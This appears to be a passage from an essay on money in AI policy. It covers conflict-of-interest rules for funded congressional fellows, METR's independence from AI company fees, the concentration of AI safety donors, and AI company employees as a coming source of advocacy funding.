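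Disclosure lets readers look for bias but cannot remove a donor's influence. Stretton's rule would go further by barring fellows from working on subjects in which their funder has an interest. If Congress applied it strictly, Open Philanthropy could not pay for AI experts to work on AI. A narrower rule could let them explain the technology but not draft bills.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. A company therefore can't respond to an unwelcome result by withholding a fee, but it can still withdraw METR's access to its models.

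AI safety funding is becoming less concentrated. The AI Safety Funder Bulletin's estimates imply a concentration equivalent to about 1.8 equal-sized donors in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share. About two-thirds of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, so a group that relies less on Coefficient Giving may rely more on OpenAI's success.

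Employees of AI companies are likely to become another large source of funding. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington could use their money, and that most of these groups think alike and have strong reasons to protect their position. Giving too much money to too few groups could also provoke a backlash. He wants donors to support a wider range of groups before the money arrives.
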